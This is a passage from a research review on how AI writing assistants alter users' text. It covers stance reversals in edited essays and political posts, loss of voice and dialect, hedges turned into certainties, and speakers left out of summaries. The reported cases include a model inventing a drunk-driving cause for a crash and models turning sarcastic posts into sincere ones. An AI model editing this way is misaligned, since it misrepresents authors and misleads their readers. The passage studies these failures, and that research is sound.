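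That revision also contained an invented cause for the accident. The draft had mentioned a windy, slippery road and then described how tiredness, distraction and alcohol affect drivers in general. GPT-5 mini added a claim that "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention had contributed to this crash. If the student had sent this version to a newspaper, the student would have publicly blamed an injured friend for the crash, which the draft had not done. The grammar edit of the same draft added no accusation and kept the student's wariness.

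In the essay about hackers, the writer concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The grammar edit added a hedge ("likely") and limited the claim to "the near term". The minimal edit, despite its name, damaged the writer's stance the most by replacing the verdict with "serious trade-offs". The general revision kept the argument that the risks outweighed the advantages.

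A third student supported self-driving cars and predicted that traffic incidents "could eventually cease" because of them. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the cars could substantially reduce crashes. Because the change weakened a favourable claim, it fits a pull toward moderate conclusions better than a general pull toward support, as does the edit of the essay about hackers.

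The changes in emotional vocabulary are also inconclusive. In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words, but also 24% to 38% more negative ones. The three sample essays, all edited by one model, were chosen to illustrate different kinds of student writing, so they can show what sort of damage occurs but not which sort is most common. Because every essay was about self-driving cars, even a full count couldn't distinguish a tendency to favor this technology from a general tendency to favor hopeful or moderate endings.

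### Posts on contested topics

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) covered more topics and measured the direction of each change. The researchers used Twitter posts from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, each labelled with the side it took. Nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families edited up to 200 posts from each side of each topic. The researchers prompted the models to improve a post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version, and gave them a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

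The researchers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used five classifiers, each of which compared a post's embedding with the average embeddings of known supporting and opposing posts. If x is the score of the original and y the score of the edited version, the bias of the edit is

β = y − x.

In one post, for example, a feminist joked that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". The post scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a proud declaration that scored 0.965, a bias of +0.261.

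The researchers then estimated the average bias for each model and topic, allowing for repeated edits of the same post. A positive average means the model's edits favoured the supporting side overall. Softening that affects both sides equally doesn't show up in this average. If a model moved every opposing post up by 0.1 and every supporting post down by 0.1, all the writers would sound less sure, but the average bias would be zero.

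Gemma 3 12B's edits shifted posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where they shifted posts toward "against". The other models behaved similarly, though a few showed no clear bias on some topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked models to write their own statements on each topic. The opinions in these statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias in the edits, so they accounted for only about a sixth of its variation. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable even though their edits shifted posts toward "against". A model's stated opinion is therefore an unreliable predictor of how it will edit someone else's.

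### Edits that switched sides

The main analysis leaves out edits that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original, because Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their own view. But this leaves the worst failures out of the results, and a user who is in a hurry or trusts the tool might still share one. An appendix reports how often such switches happened. The table shows the rates for Gemma 3 12B, which had some of the highest, and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment.

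| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

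In the main analysis, the researchers calculated Gemma's average bias on posts against feminism using only the 39% of edits that kept the author's stance. They found a similar pattern of bias when they included the edits that switched sides. Luna kept the author's stance much more often than Gemma, but it still appeared to reverse nearly one in five posts against feminism when explicitly told to keep their meaning.

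Some of these reversals must be classifier errors. The classifiers correctly classified about 82% of the original posts on feminism and 92% of those on climate change. But random errors would have produced switches in both directions, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's edits of pro-feminist posts appeared to switch. A more worrying possibility is that the classifiers misclassify cheerful wording as support, which would inflate the number of switches in only one direction.

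Other switches in stance are obvious to any reader. One author mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model took the sarcasm literally, removed the one word that signaled it, and produced a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice with a hashtag calling for climate action. Llama 3.1 8B similarly rewrote a post that called abortion murder into one that praised a woman's courage under a pro-choice hashtag.

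Some of the scores for atheism are harder to interpret. One post listed biblical commandments against murder, adultery and theft, and the classifiers counted it as opposition to atheism, with a score of 0.242. After a Ministral model added emojis and a blessing, the score fell to 0.065. The edited post sounds more religious, but it isn't clear that the author's view of atheism changed. But the scores do respond to political content. When the researchers told Gemma that it supported conservative or liberal views, its biases shifted in the expected directions.

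The general shift toward "in favor" may partly reflect a preference for positive posts. Asking for a more engaging post encourages enthusiasm, and making a hostile post enthusiastic can reverse its stance. One author asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. In Qwen3-32B's rewrite, the question became whether people were ready to embrace the power of experience. The same preference could explain the exception for atheism, since arguing for atheism often means denying something. Gemma turned a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into a tribute to how his story inspires people.

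A political leaning could produce many of the same results. In a related task, the models wrote posts from one-sentence arguments on eight topics. About 32% of Gemma's posts from arguments against gun control came out in favour of it. On the death penalty, 22% of its posts from supporting arguments came out against it, while only 0.3% of those from opposing arguments came out in favour. These shifts could reflect a liberal leaning or a preference for gentler positions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need posts that express the same view in both hopeful and angry terms.

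### How firm the edited opinions sound to readers

Classifiers can misjudge posts in ways people would not, so it helps to compare their scores with human judgments. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on mainstream political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writer could correct. Other people rated both versions without knowing that some came from a model. On scales of 0 to 100, the models' versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

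These averages include cases where the model saw only a bullet-point list or a number showing how much the writer agreed with a proposition. The changes were smaller when the model received the whole paragraph. Across 20 rated qualities, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the number, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

The results suggest that models don't always soften opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays in a separate trial, but participants in that trial had a model generate much of the text. Clearer prose may also sound more extreme even when the claim is unchanged, because readers no longer have to work out what the writer thinks. Confidence rose most for writers who had sounded unsure, with those near the bottom of the confidence scale gaining 18.3 points and those near the top gaining 2.6. Edits would therefore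 be among the most misleading for writers who deliberately expressed doubt because the evidence was weak.

### Stronger models and unusual arguments

No published study appears to have repeated the essay experiment with stronger models. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were small, fast models even when they were new. The researchers label the Claude Haiku model 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in others, so it is unclear which version they used. Neither experiment included the most capable models available in late 2026, which may have lower reversal rates.

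Luna's lower rates suggest that newer models might do better, but larger models don't reliably do so. The larger Llama and Gemma models reversed fewer posts against feminism than the smaller ones in their families, but Qwen3-32B reversed 36% of them, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B. The open-weight GPT-OSS 20B reversed 17%, slightly below Luna's rate, but it refused to edit almost 9% of all posts, and the researchers left refusals out. Most of the refused posts were offensive, so the rest may have been easier to edit faithfully.

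No experiment has directly tested whether models damage unpopular arguments more than popular ones. The closest evidence comes from posts rejecting climate change, a minority view. Gemma reversed the stance of these posts about nine times as often as that of posts on the other side. But they may also be more sarcastic or hostile, and either quality could cause a model to make mistakes. The models also pulled posts toward opposing the death penalty, even though Gallup's polls have found for decades that more Americans support it than oppose it. This suggests that models don't simply follow the majority.

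There is even less evidence about unusual reasons. The student who wrote about the car accident did not want a self-driving car because driving is "very calming and enjoyable". The student kept this personal reason when revising, and GPT-5 mini kept it in the grammar edit. In its general revision, the model replaced it with reasons almost anyone might give, namely technical, legal and educational gaps.

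A proper test could use pairs of drafts that reach the same conclusion in the same number of words, one for a common reason and one for a rare reason. Researchers would ask a model to correct or improve each draft and count how often the reason survived. They could then repeat the test with popular and unpopular conclusions to see whether models tend to preserve common reasons, popular conclusions or both.

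## Editing experiments on voice, register and dialect

An edit can keep every claim an author makes and still change the author's voice, register (how formal the language is) or dialect. Researchers have counted such changes in several recent experiments and found that they were often large and similar from one model to the next. But counting them can't establish whether the author would mind.

### Personal stories rewritten by three models

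In March 2026, van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken interviews. Each model rewrote every story once under each of the three instructions described earlier (improve and keep the meaning, improve and keep the voice, or just rewrite), for a total of 2,700 rewrites.

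The table shows how nine of the 13 markers of style changed under the first instruction, averaged over the three models. The other four, which measure repetition in words and letter patterns, also moved toward more variety.

| Marker | Average change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Function words ("the", "of", "that") | −8% | −1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
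| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +9% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| Sentence length | +7% | +0.33 |

An effect size compares a change with how much the marker ordinarily varies:

d = (average in the rewrites − average in the originals) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical value is from the average. If words averaged 4.0 letters in the originals and 4.3 in the rewrites, with a standard deviation of 0.2, d would be 1.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Average word length varies little between stories, so even a 9% rise is a large effect. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, van Nuenen divided by the standard deviation of the changes instead, so those three effect sizes aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

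All three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least, with an average absolute effect size of 0.60, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. The models changed the stories about as much when the prompt only asked for a rewrite, so the word "improve" doesn't explain the changes.

The loss of contractions depended on the kind of story, with an effect size of −1.15 in the interview transcripts, −0.53 in the Reddit posts and −0.11 in the recollections. GPT-5.4 added a few contractions to the recollections, and van Nuenen suggests that models move both formal and informal texts toward a common register. That doesn't fit every case, since GPT-5.4 also added contractions to the Reddit posts, which already had the most. For the transcripts, moving toward written prose may be the right response to a request to improve the text.

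The rewrites also became hard to match to their originals by style, though a reader could easily match most of them by plot. For each rewrite, van Nuenen searched all 300 originals for the closest match in letter patterns and word length. This found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* describes a similar convergence in text polished by older models, which reduced the variance in a measure of writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

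The study of personal stories has no human revisions for comparison, so it can't show how much a human editor would have changed the same markers. A good copyeditor would also split run-on sentences and add commas. The student essays on self-driving cars offer some comparison, since the models cut pronouns there far more than the students did when revising their own work.

### What an instruction to keep the voice changed

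Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average effect size by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. About 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction. The exceptions were contractions, which GPT-5.4 and Claude now slightly increased, and sentence length, which they now reduced. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction, since Claude and Gemini changed the stories more with the instruction (0.93 and 0.97) than GPT-5.4 did without it (0.60).

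The instruction reduced the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but reduced those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen tentatively concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes.

One possible reason is that a model can leave out an emotional flourish without changing the rest of the sentence, whereas tighter phrasing removes function words as a side effect. Changing "the way that I felt about it" to "my feelings" removes five of them, and the model could have kept them only by keeping the original construction. The study didn't test this explanation, and the instruction did prevent some other losses. It eliminated the average loss of contractions and nearly all the loss of clauses about actions and perceptions. Models may instead protect the features that people associate with voice, such as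 contractions, and overlook words like "of". The prompt also mentioned emotional tone, which could explain the result on emotion words.

Asking Claude to preserve the voice made the stories more alike. Of 58 measures of style, 95% varied less between stories after that rewrite, compared with 78% when Claude was asked only to improve them. In one story, the narrator noticed that a stranger in an online group had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and sent a message to ask if they were okay. Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and a happiness that "settles over you softly". Van Nuenen chose this example because the changes were large, but it shows how a model can treat "preserve the voice" as a request for a more expressive one.

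### When a change of style changes the meaning

The rewrites' embedding similarity to the originals averaged 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the changes mainly affected form. However, in several of the printed examples, the rewrites also changed what the narrator said.

| Original | Rewrite | What changed |
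|---|---|---|
| "I can't stop crying" | "I cannot stop crying" | The register, but not the claim |
| "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities" | "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown" | Mild advice became an absolute rule |
| "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy" | A "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay | Something the narrator enjoys became a compulsion |

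In the second example, the chief financial officer of a health insurer said in an interview that selling insurance was what "we primarily do here". Gemini changed this to the speaker's own "primary focus", so a description of the company became a description of one person's job. The edit looks like a change of phrasing, and a quick reader would probably accept it.

Hesitation is especially easy to lose in editing. Suppose a woman writes about leaving her father's house, "I think I was angry, or maybe I was just tired." An assistant might change this to "I left feeling angry and exhausted." The new sentence is shorter and more confident, but she had said she didn't know which she felt, and her uncertainty may be the point of the story.

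Words such as "because" became less common (d = −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" (d = +0.58) and phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" (d = +0.49) became more common. In an invented example, "I quit because my manager read my messages out loud" becomes "The situation led to a realization about boundaries, and I moved on." The new version doesn't say what the manager did, so a reader can no longer check or dispute the reason for quitting.

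The instruction to preserve the voice reduced the rise in abstract nouns by about three-quarters, but it reduced the fall in causal words by only 17%. An author who wants to keep her reasons would therefore do better to ask for that directly. Causal words are an imperfect measure of reasons, though, because a writer can explain something without using "because". In a story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 added a "because" that made explicit a connection the narrator had only implied.

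### Regional English and African American English

Varieties of English differ in what counts as a grammatical error. Many speakers of Indian English say "discuss about", which an American teacher would mark as wrong. An assistant that applies only one variety's standard will treat usage accepted in another as a mistake.

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested five small open models on 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, most of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. The study looked for 108 words, polite phrases and grammatical forms typical of these varieties. In one example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

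When the prompt asked for a more professional and grammatically correct text, the models removed 53.1% of these features. They removed 71.5% of polite phrases such as "Respected sir", 56.3% of grammatical features and 37.1% of vocabulary features. Navneet and colleagues also report a much lower overall rate of 10.26%, but this is an average over all outputs from their three prompts and apparently includes the many texts that had none of these features to begin with.

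A prompt to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" lowered the average loss by 29%. A neutral request to improve clarity and grammar lowered it by 19%, so much of the benefit came from no longer asking for a professional text. A model can also keep a word but change its meaning. In the researchers' judgment, one model's edit reduced "kindly" from a sign of respect for rank to general politeness. Qwen3-8B lost the fewest regional features, but its outputs also had the lowest embedding similarity to the originals, so it may not have been the most faithful editor. No speakers of these varieties rated the results.

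*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on African American English, a dialect with more than 30 million speakers. The researchers had a model translate 17,479 tweets from the dialect into standard American English. They then gave the six models the beginning of a tweet and two possible continuations, one in each variety. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation, even when the tweet began in African American English. When asked to pick the better continuation, Phi-4 chose the standard one 60% of the time. Gemma 3 chose the dialect one 63% of the time, but only 43% of the time on a separate test set.

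The preference for standard English was strongest for negative concord, in which two negatives express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". The earlier ambiguous example, "We didn't see no change on the east ward", clearly means that nothing changed if its author speaks a dialect with this rule. An assistant that corrected it to "We did see a change" would reverse the author's medical observation.

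The result makes it plausible that models would standardize the dialect in an edit. It doesn't show how often they do, because the task was to choose a continuation, whereas a model that edits works from the author's whole sentence.

### Writers in a second language

Students often use "you", "we" and questions to draw readers into an argument. In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, Jiang and Hyland (2025) compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. The students' essays had 16.99 such appeals to the reader per 1,000 words, and ChatGPT's had 5.40. The students asked 134 questions and ChatGPT asked six. In *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), Jiang and Hyland also found that ChatGPT's essays had fewer hedges and fewer expressions of certainty or attitude.

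These students were native speakers, and ChatGPT wrote its essays from scratch. The comparison therefore shows the style a model tends toward when it has no draft to follow. In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested whether editing moves second-language writing in the same direction. They had four models polish 106 essays by university students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Pronouns such as "we" and "you" fell from 17.16 per 1,000 words to between 1.92 and 4.55, depending on the model.

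The models differed in how they handled hedges. The students used 7.97 per 1,000 words. Gemini 1.5 cut this to 3.98, GPT-4o left it almost unchanged at 7.88, and DeepSeek V3.2 raised it to 8.68. Even when the rate stays the same, a model can misrepresent how sure students were by deleting one "perhaps" and adding another where the student was certain.

Liu and Zhu argue that the models preserved the students' core meaning while removing their personal stance. One of their examples suggests that some of the meaning changed too. A student wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant" and gave as a reason that smoking harms everyone. GPT-4o replaced this with a statement that secondhand smoke is "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard", which turned a personal feeling into a claim about what everyone accepts.

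The prompt limits what this experiment can show about ordinary editing. Liu and Zhu told the models to meet "the standards of elite American/British academic discourse", and many teachers of that style discourage "you" and "I hate". The models may have been following this instruction. Liu and Zhu acknowledge the problem and recommend a comparison with a neutral prompt.

They also treat the smaller spread in the polished essays as evidence that the models erased differences between students. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the pronoun count fell from 22.86 to 5.58. But the average fell by a larger proportion, so the spread relative to the average more than doubled. The standard deviation shrank because a count that is close to zero in most essays can't vary much.

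*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that editing by models makes writing completely uniform. When models polished abstracts by Chinese scientists who weren't native speakers of English, the vocabulary became more sophisticated and the sentence structure simpler, but the abstracts still differed in complexity from native speakers' writing.

### Suggestions and drafts that aren't the author's

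Some tools influence style before the writer has finished a sentence. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Some received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. A classifier could tell Indian from American texts with 90.6% accuracy when participants wrote without suggestions, but only 83.5% when they wrote with them.

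The participants wrote about food, festivals and famous people, so suggestions like pizza or Christmas could account for part of this effect. But the effect was larger in an email asking for leave, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the suggestions had just corrected the Indians' grammar. Errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, so corrected grammar is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The Indian texts moved toward the Americans' usual style more than the reverse.

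AI drafts can also shift Americans away from their usual style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to an imaginary boss in their own languages. Without AI drafts, the Japanese used more apologies and polite forms of request than the Americans. Each participant then received two AI drafts they could edit, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. With the direct draft, the Japanese used 3.70 fewer markers of indirectness per 100 words than in their unaided emails. With the apologetic draft, the Americans used 4.90 more. A draft in a participant's usual style changed the count by about half a marker or less.

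The larger shift from an unfamiliar style is unsurprising, because on average at least 85% of the final text came from the draft. Someone who sends a draft almost unchanged takes on its style, so the shift is largest when that style is furthest from their own. Sakai and colleagues also picked the drafts for maximum contrast. Both experiments are therefore weaker evidence about a tool that edits what someone has already written, but they do show that people often accept a style they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

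### Why an author may want standard English

Many people who write in a second language or a regional variety ask for standard English on purpose. A chemist in Wuhan may fear that a reviewer will take an odd preposition for careless science, and a job applicant in Lagos may get only one chance with a recruiter in London. If readers do judge them by their English, an assistant that protects every regional phrase harms them for the sake of someone else's principle. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) recognizes that generative AI may open academic publishing to more people while strengthening the standard that kept them out.

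The reader may also be a program. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, models labelled posts in African American English and their standard English versions as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of posts received a different label in standard English, even after the researchers restricted the test to reduce translation errors. If such a model will process an applicant's letter, the applicant has a practical reason to standardize it, however unfair that is.

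None of these experiments measured how human readers treat a writer before and after an edit, so they can't show how large the penalty is or when it applies. They also can't show that a particular author wants standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found unrequested corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. Models asked to write in a regional variety tend to exaggerate its features, according to *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*. Keeping the phrases an author has already used avoids this exaggeration.

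Counts of style features don't distinguish between losses the author would regret and losses the author wanted. An author may also dislike one effect of an edit but still be content with the result. In a separate trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model said their essays were less in their own voice but were about as satisfied as people who wrote without one.

An accountant in Chennai might keep "kindly do the needful" in a note to a colleague but cut it from a letter to a client in Boston. If an assistant removed the phrase from both, a count of lost dialect phrases would be the same for each, though the writer wanted only one of the removals. The assistant therefore needs to know who will read the text, and should ask if it doesn't.

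## Shortening experiments on hedges, scope and minority views

Most of what researchers know about what is lost when text is shortened comes from model-written summaries of research papers, video transcripts, parliamentary debates and large collections of public comments. The models often made claims firmer or broader than the originals, and they represented some people's views less fully than others'. Shortening a user's own memo is a different task, so how far these results apply to it depends on what caused the losses.

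### From a study's patients to people in general

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full-length medical articles from leading journals. The models included DeepSeek and versions of GPT, Llama and Claude, and the newest dated from early 2025.

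The researchers coded a text as generalized if it presented any result in the present tense, as true of a whole category, or as a recommendation.

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific result to general statement | A weekly dose of dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | The drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
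| Past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase" it |
| Description to recommendation | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in heart patients | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach |

Changing a single word can broaden a claim. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", so a finding about the patients in one study reads as a general fact about the surgery.

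Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a generalized conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, the share of summaries with one was 46% for DeepSeek, 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 89% for Llama 3.3. In the researchers' statistical model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (40%) did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 30% of the experts' summaries had generalized, for example, about 68% of the models' would have. The comparison included no Claude models, which probably made the models look worse as a group. The experts' summaries were not significantly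 more general than the articles, so shortening an article doesn't by itself require broader claims.

When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with a simple request. DeepSeek's rate of generalized conclusions rose from 46% to 87%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. The prompt didn't mention scope, which could explain why it didn't reduce generalization, but not why generalization increased.

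The coding depends on the form of a sentence, but a change of tense doesn't always broaden a claim. More than half of all 200 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence supported it. The coding also treats scope separately from hedging. "The treatment may help children" is hedged, but it covers all children instead of only those in the trial. An editor who checks only that every "may" and "probably" survived would miss the broader scope.

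### How newer models change certainty

No exact repeat of this experiment on 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured how sure a text sounds before and after a model rewrites it. If c(x) is the certainty a text x expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original).

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, with neither labeled as the original, instead of trying to measure c directly. Human raters often disagreed about the same comparisons, but the model matched their average judgment better than a typical rater did.

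In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a scan. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase dropped the doubt and attributed the finding to the disease. The table shows how often larger models changed the certainty of single sentences when they rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports and when they paraphrased radiology findings.

| Model | News: surer | News: less sure | Radiology: surer | Radiology: less sure |
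|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

A request for a news story invites a more confident style, so the radiology results are better evidence of what a model does when it should only change the wording. Even there, all three models increased certainty more often than they reduced it. But GPT-5.4 made scientific findings less certain roughly twice as often as it made them more certain, so it is too simple to say that models remove hedges.

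The researchers also tested five models, most of them smaller, on whole documents, including 500 academic abstracts. The models stated 11% to 23% of the abstracts' claims with more certainty and no more than 4% with less, counting only claims the researchers could match to one in the output. These tasks, which included summarizing, are closer to shortening a draft, but the researchers haven't yet checked this version of their measure against human raters.

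In the single-sentence tasks, differences in length didn't fully account for the changes in certainty, so models were doing more than cutting hedges to save words. Belem and colleagues also asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and found no meaningful link between their answers and how they changed the claim's certainty. If that holds for personal writing, a model should be about as likely to keep a writer's hedges whether or not it agrees with her claim.

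Current models still overstate evidence when they write reports from many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored conclusions from seven research systems against the documents they cited. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol were materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The systems had to weigh conflicting documents, unlike an assistant editing a single memo, but the results are a reason not to rely on Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 advice to choose Claude for summaries of science.

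Replacing one hedge with another also risks changing how certain a claim sounds. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.4, matched phrases such as "very likely" and "somewhat uncertain" to numbers poorly. An assistant that needs to save space would do better to keep the author's "probably" than to look for an equivalent.

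### Conversational hedges

People also express doubt in ways that look like padding. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) counted two kinds of hedge in the transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos about medicine. Conversational hedges included expressions meaning "maybe", "kind of", "I feel that" and "I wonder", while formal ones included "possibility", "it is considered that" and "not necessarily".

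When a small Qwen2 model summarized the transcripts, conversational hedges fell by about four-fifths, to 9 per 1,000 words, while formal hedges rose slightly, to 5 per 1,000. These are rates, so a summary much shorter than its transcript could still contain fewer formal hedges in total. The model turned hesitant speech into something closer to a written explanation. It didn't simply make the speakers sound surer, since the rate of words that express certainty also fell.

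This could matter a great deal for informal writers. Imagine two teachers who are equally unsure about a new timetable. One writes, "It is possible that the new timetable tires younger pupils." The other writes, "I dunno, maybe it's just my class, but it kind of feels like the little ones are more tired." A model that behaves like the summarizer would probably keep the first teacher's doubt and might shorten the second's message to "The new timetable tires younger pupils." The second teacher would then seem more certain than her colleague, only because she writes the way she talks. The edit would also drop "maybe it's just my class", which limits the scope of her claim.

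Some conversational hedges are padding. Speakers use "kind of" to fill a pause or to be polite, and a count from a word list can't separate those uses from real doubt. The evidence also comes only from speech in one language and from a single small model that was already old in 2026. Most of the videos contained false or misleading medical information, so their speakers may not be typical.

Wake and colleagues also found that another model made more errors when it was given the summaries. It misclassified 32 of 64 misleading videos as reliable from the summaries, compared with only one from the full transcripts. Missing hedges may have contributed, but the summaries had also lost emotional and personal language and gained technical and institutional terms. A third version consisted of medical sentences copied verbatim from the transcripts. It showed no significant change in either kind of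 hedge, but in a sample of eight videos it left out more than three-quarters of the relevant sentences.

### Who is missing from summaries of debates

When a model summarizes a debate with many speakers, it can leave some of them out entirely. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker. The researchers scored how closely this matched the original speech, giving 0 if the summary omitted the speaker and higher scores for closer matches.

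They estimated how the expected score, μ, depended on when a person spoke. If x runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end, the model is

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x².

For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients were −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Halfway through a debate, the right-hand side is therefore about −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. The table gives the scores this equation implies for all five models.

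| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Every model except GPT-5 represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate worst. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while the two small open models favoured late ones and left many people out entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help, but summarizing each speech separately first did.

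After allowing for position, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models still covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. The difference came mainly from omissions in the summaries, not from false statements about what people had said. A simple preference for the majority can't explain this pattern, because the largest group in the parliament was on the centre-right. The analysis didn't control for the speeches' topics or how clearly the speakers made their points, so it can't establish that the models favoured left-wing opinions as such.

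Speakers of less widely used languages also scored lower, even when the models worked from official English translations. The researchers suggest those translations may already have lost information. The measure may also work less well in these languages.

These results show that a model can leave out a view for reasons unrelated to its quality or popularity. They don't measure how models treat dissenting views, because a person who speaks in the middle of a debate may agree with everyone else.

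### Rare opinions in public comments

The largest study of minority views is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested 18 models on Americans' answers to ten questions about policy and society. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, the models summarized 1,000 answers at once. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each answer.

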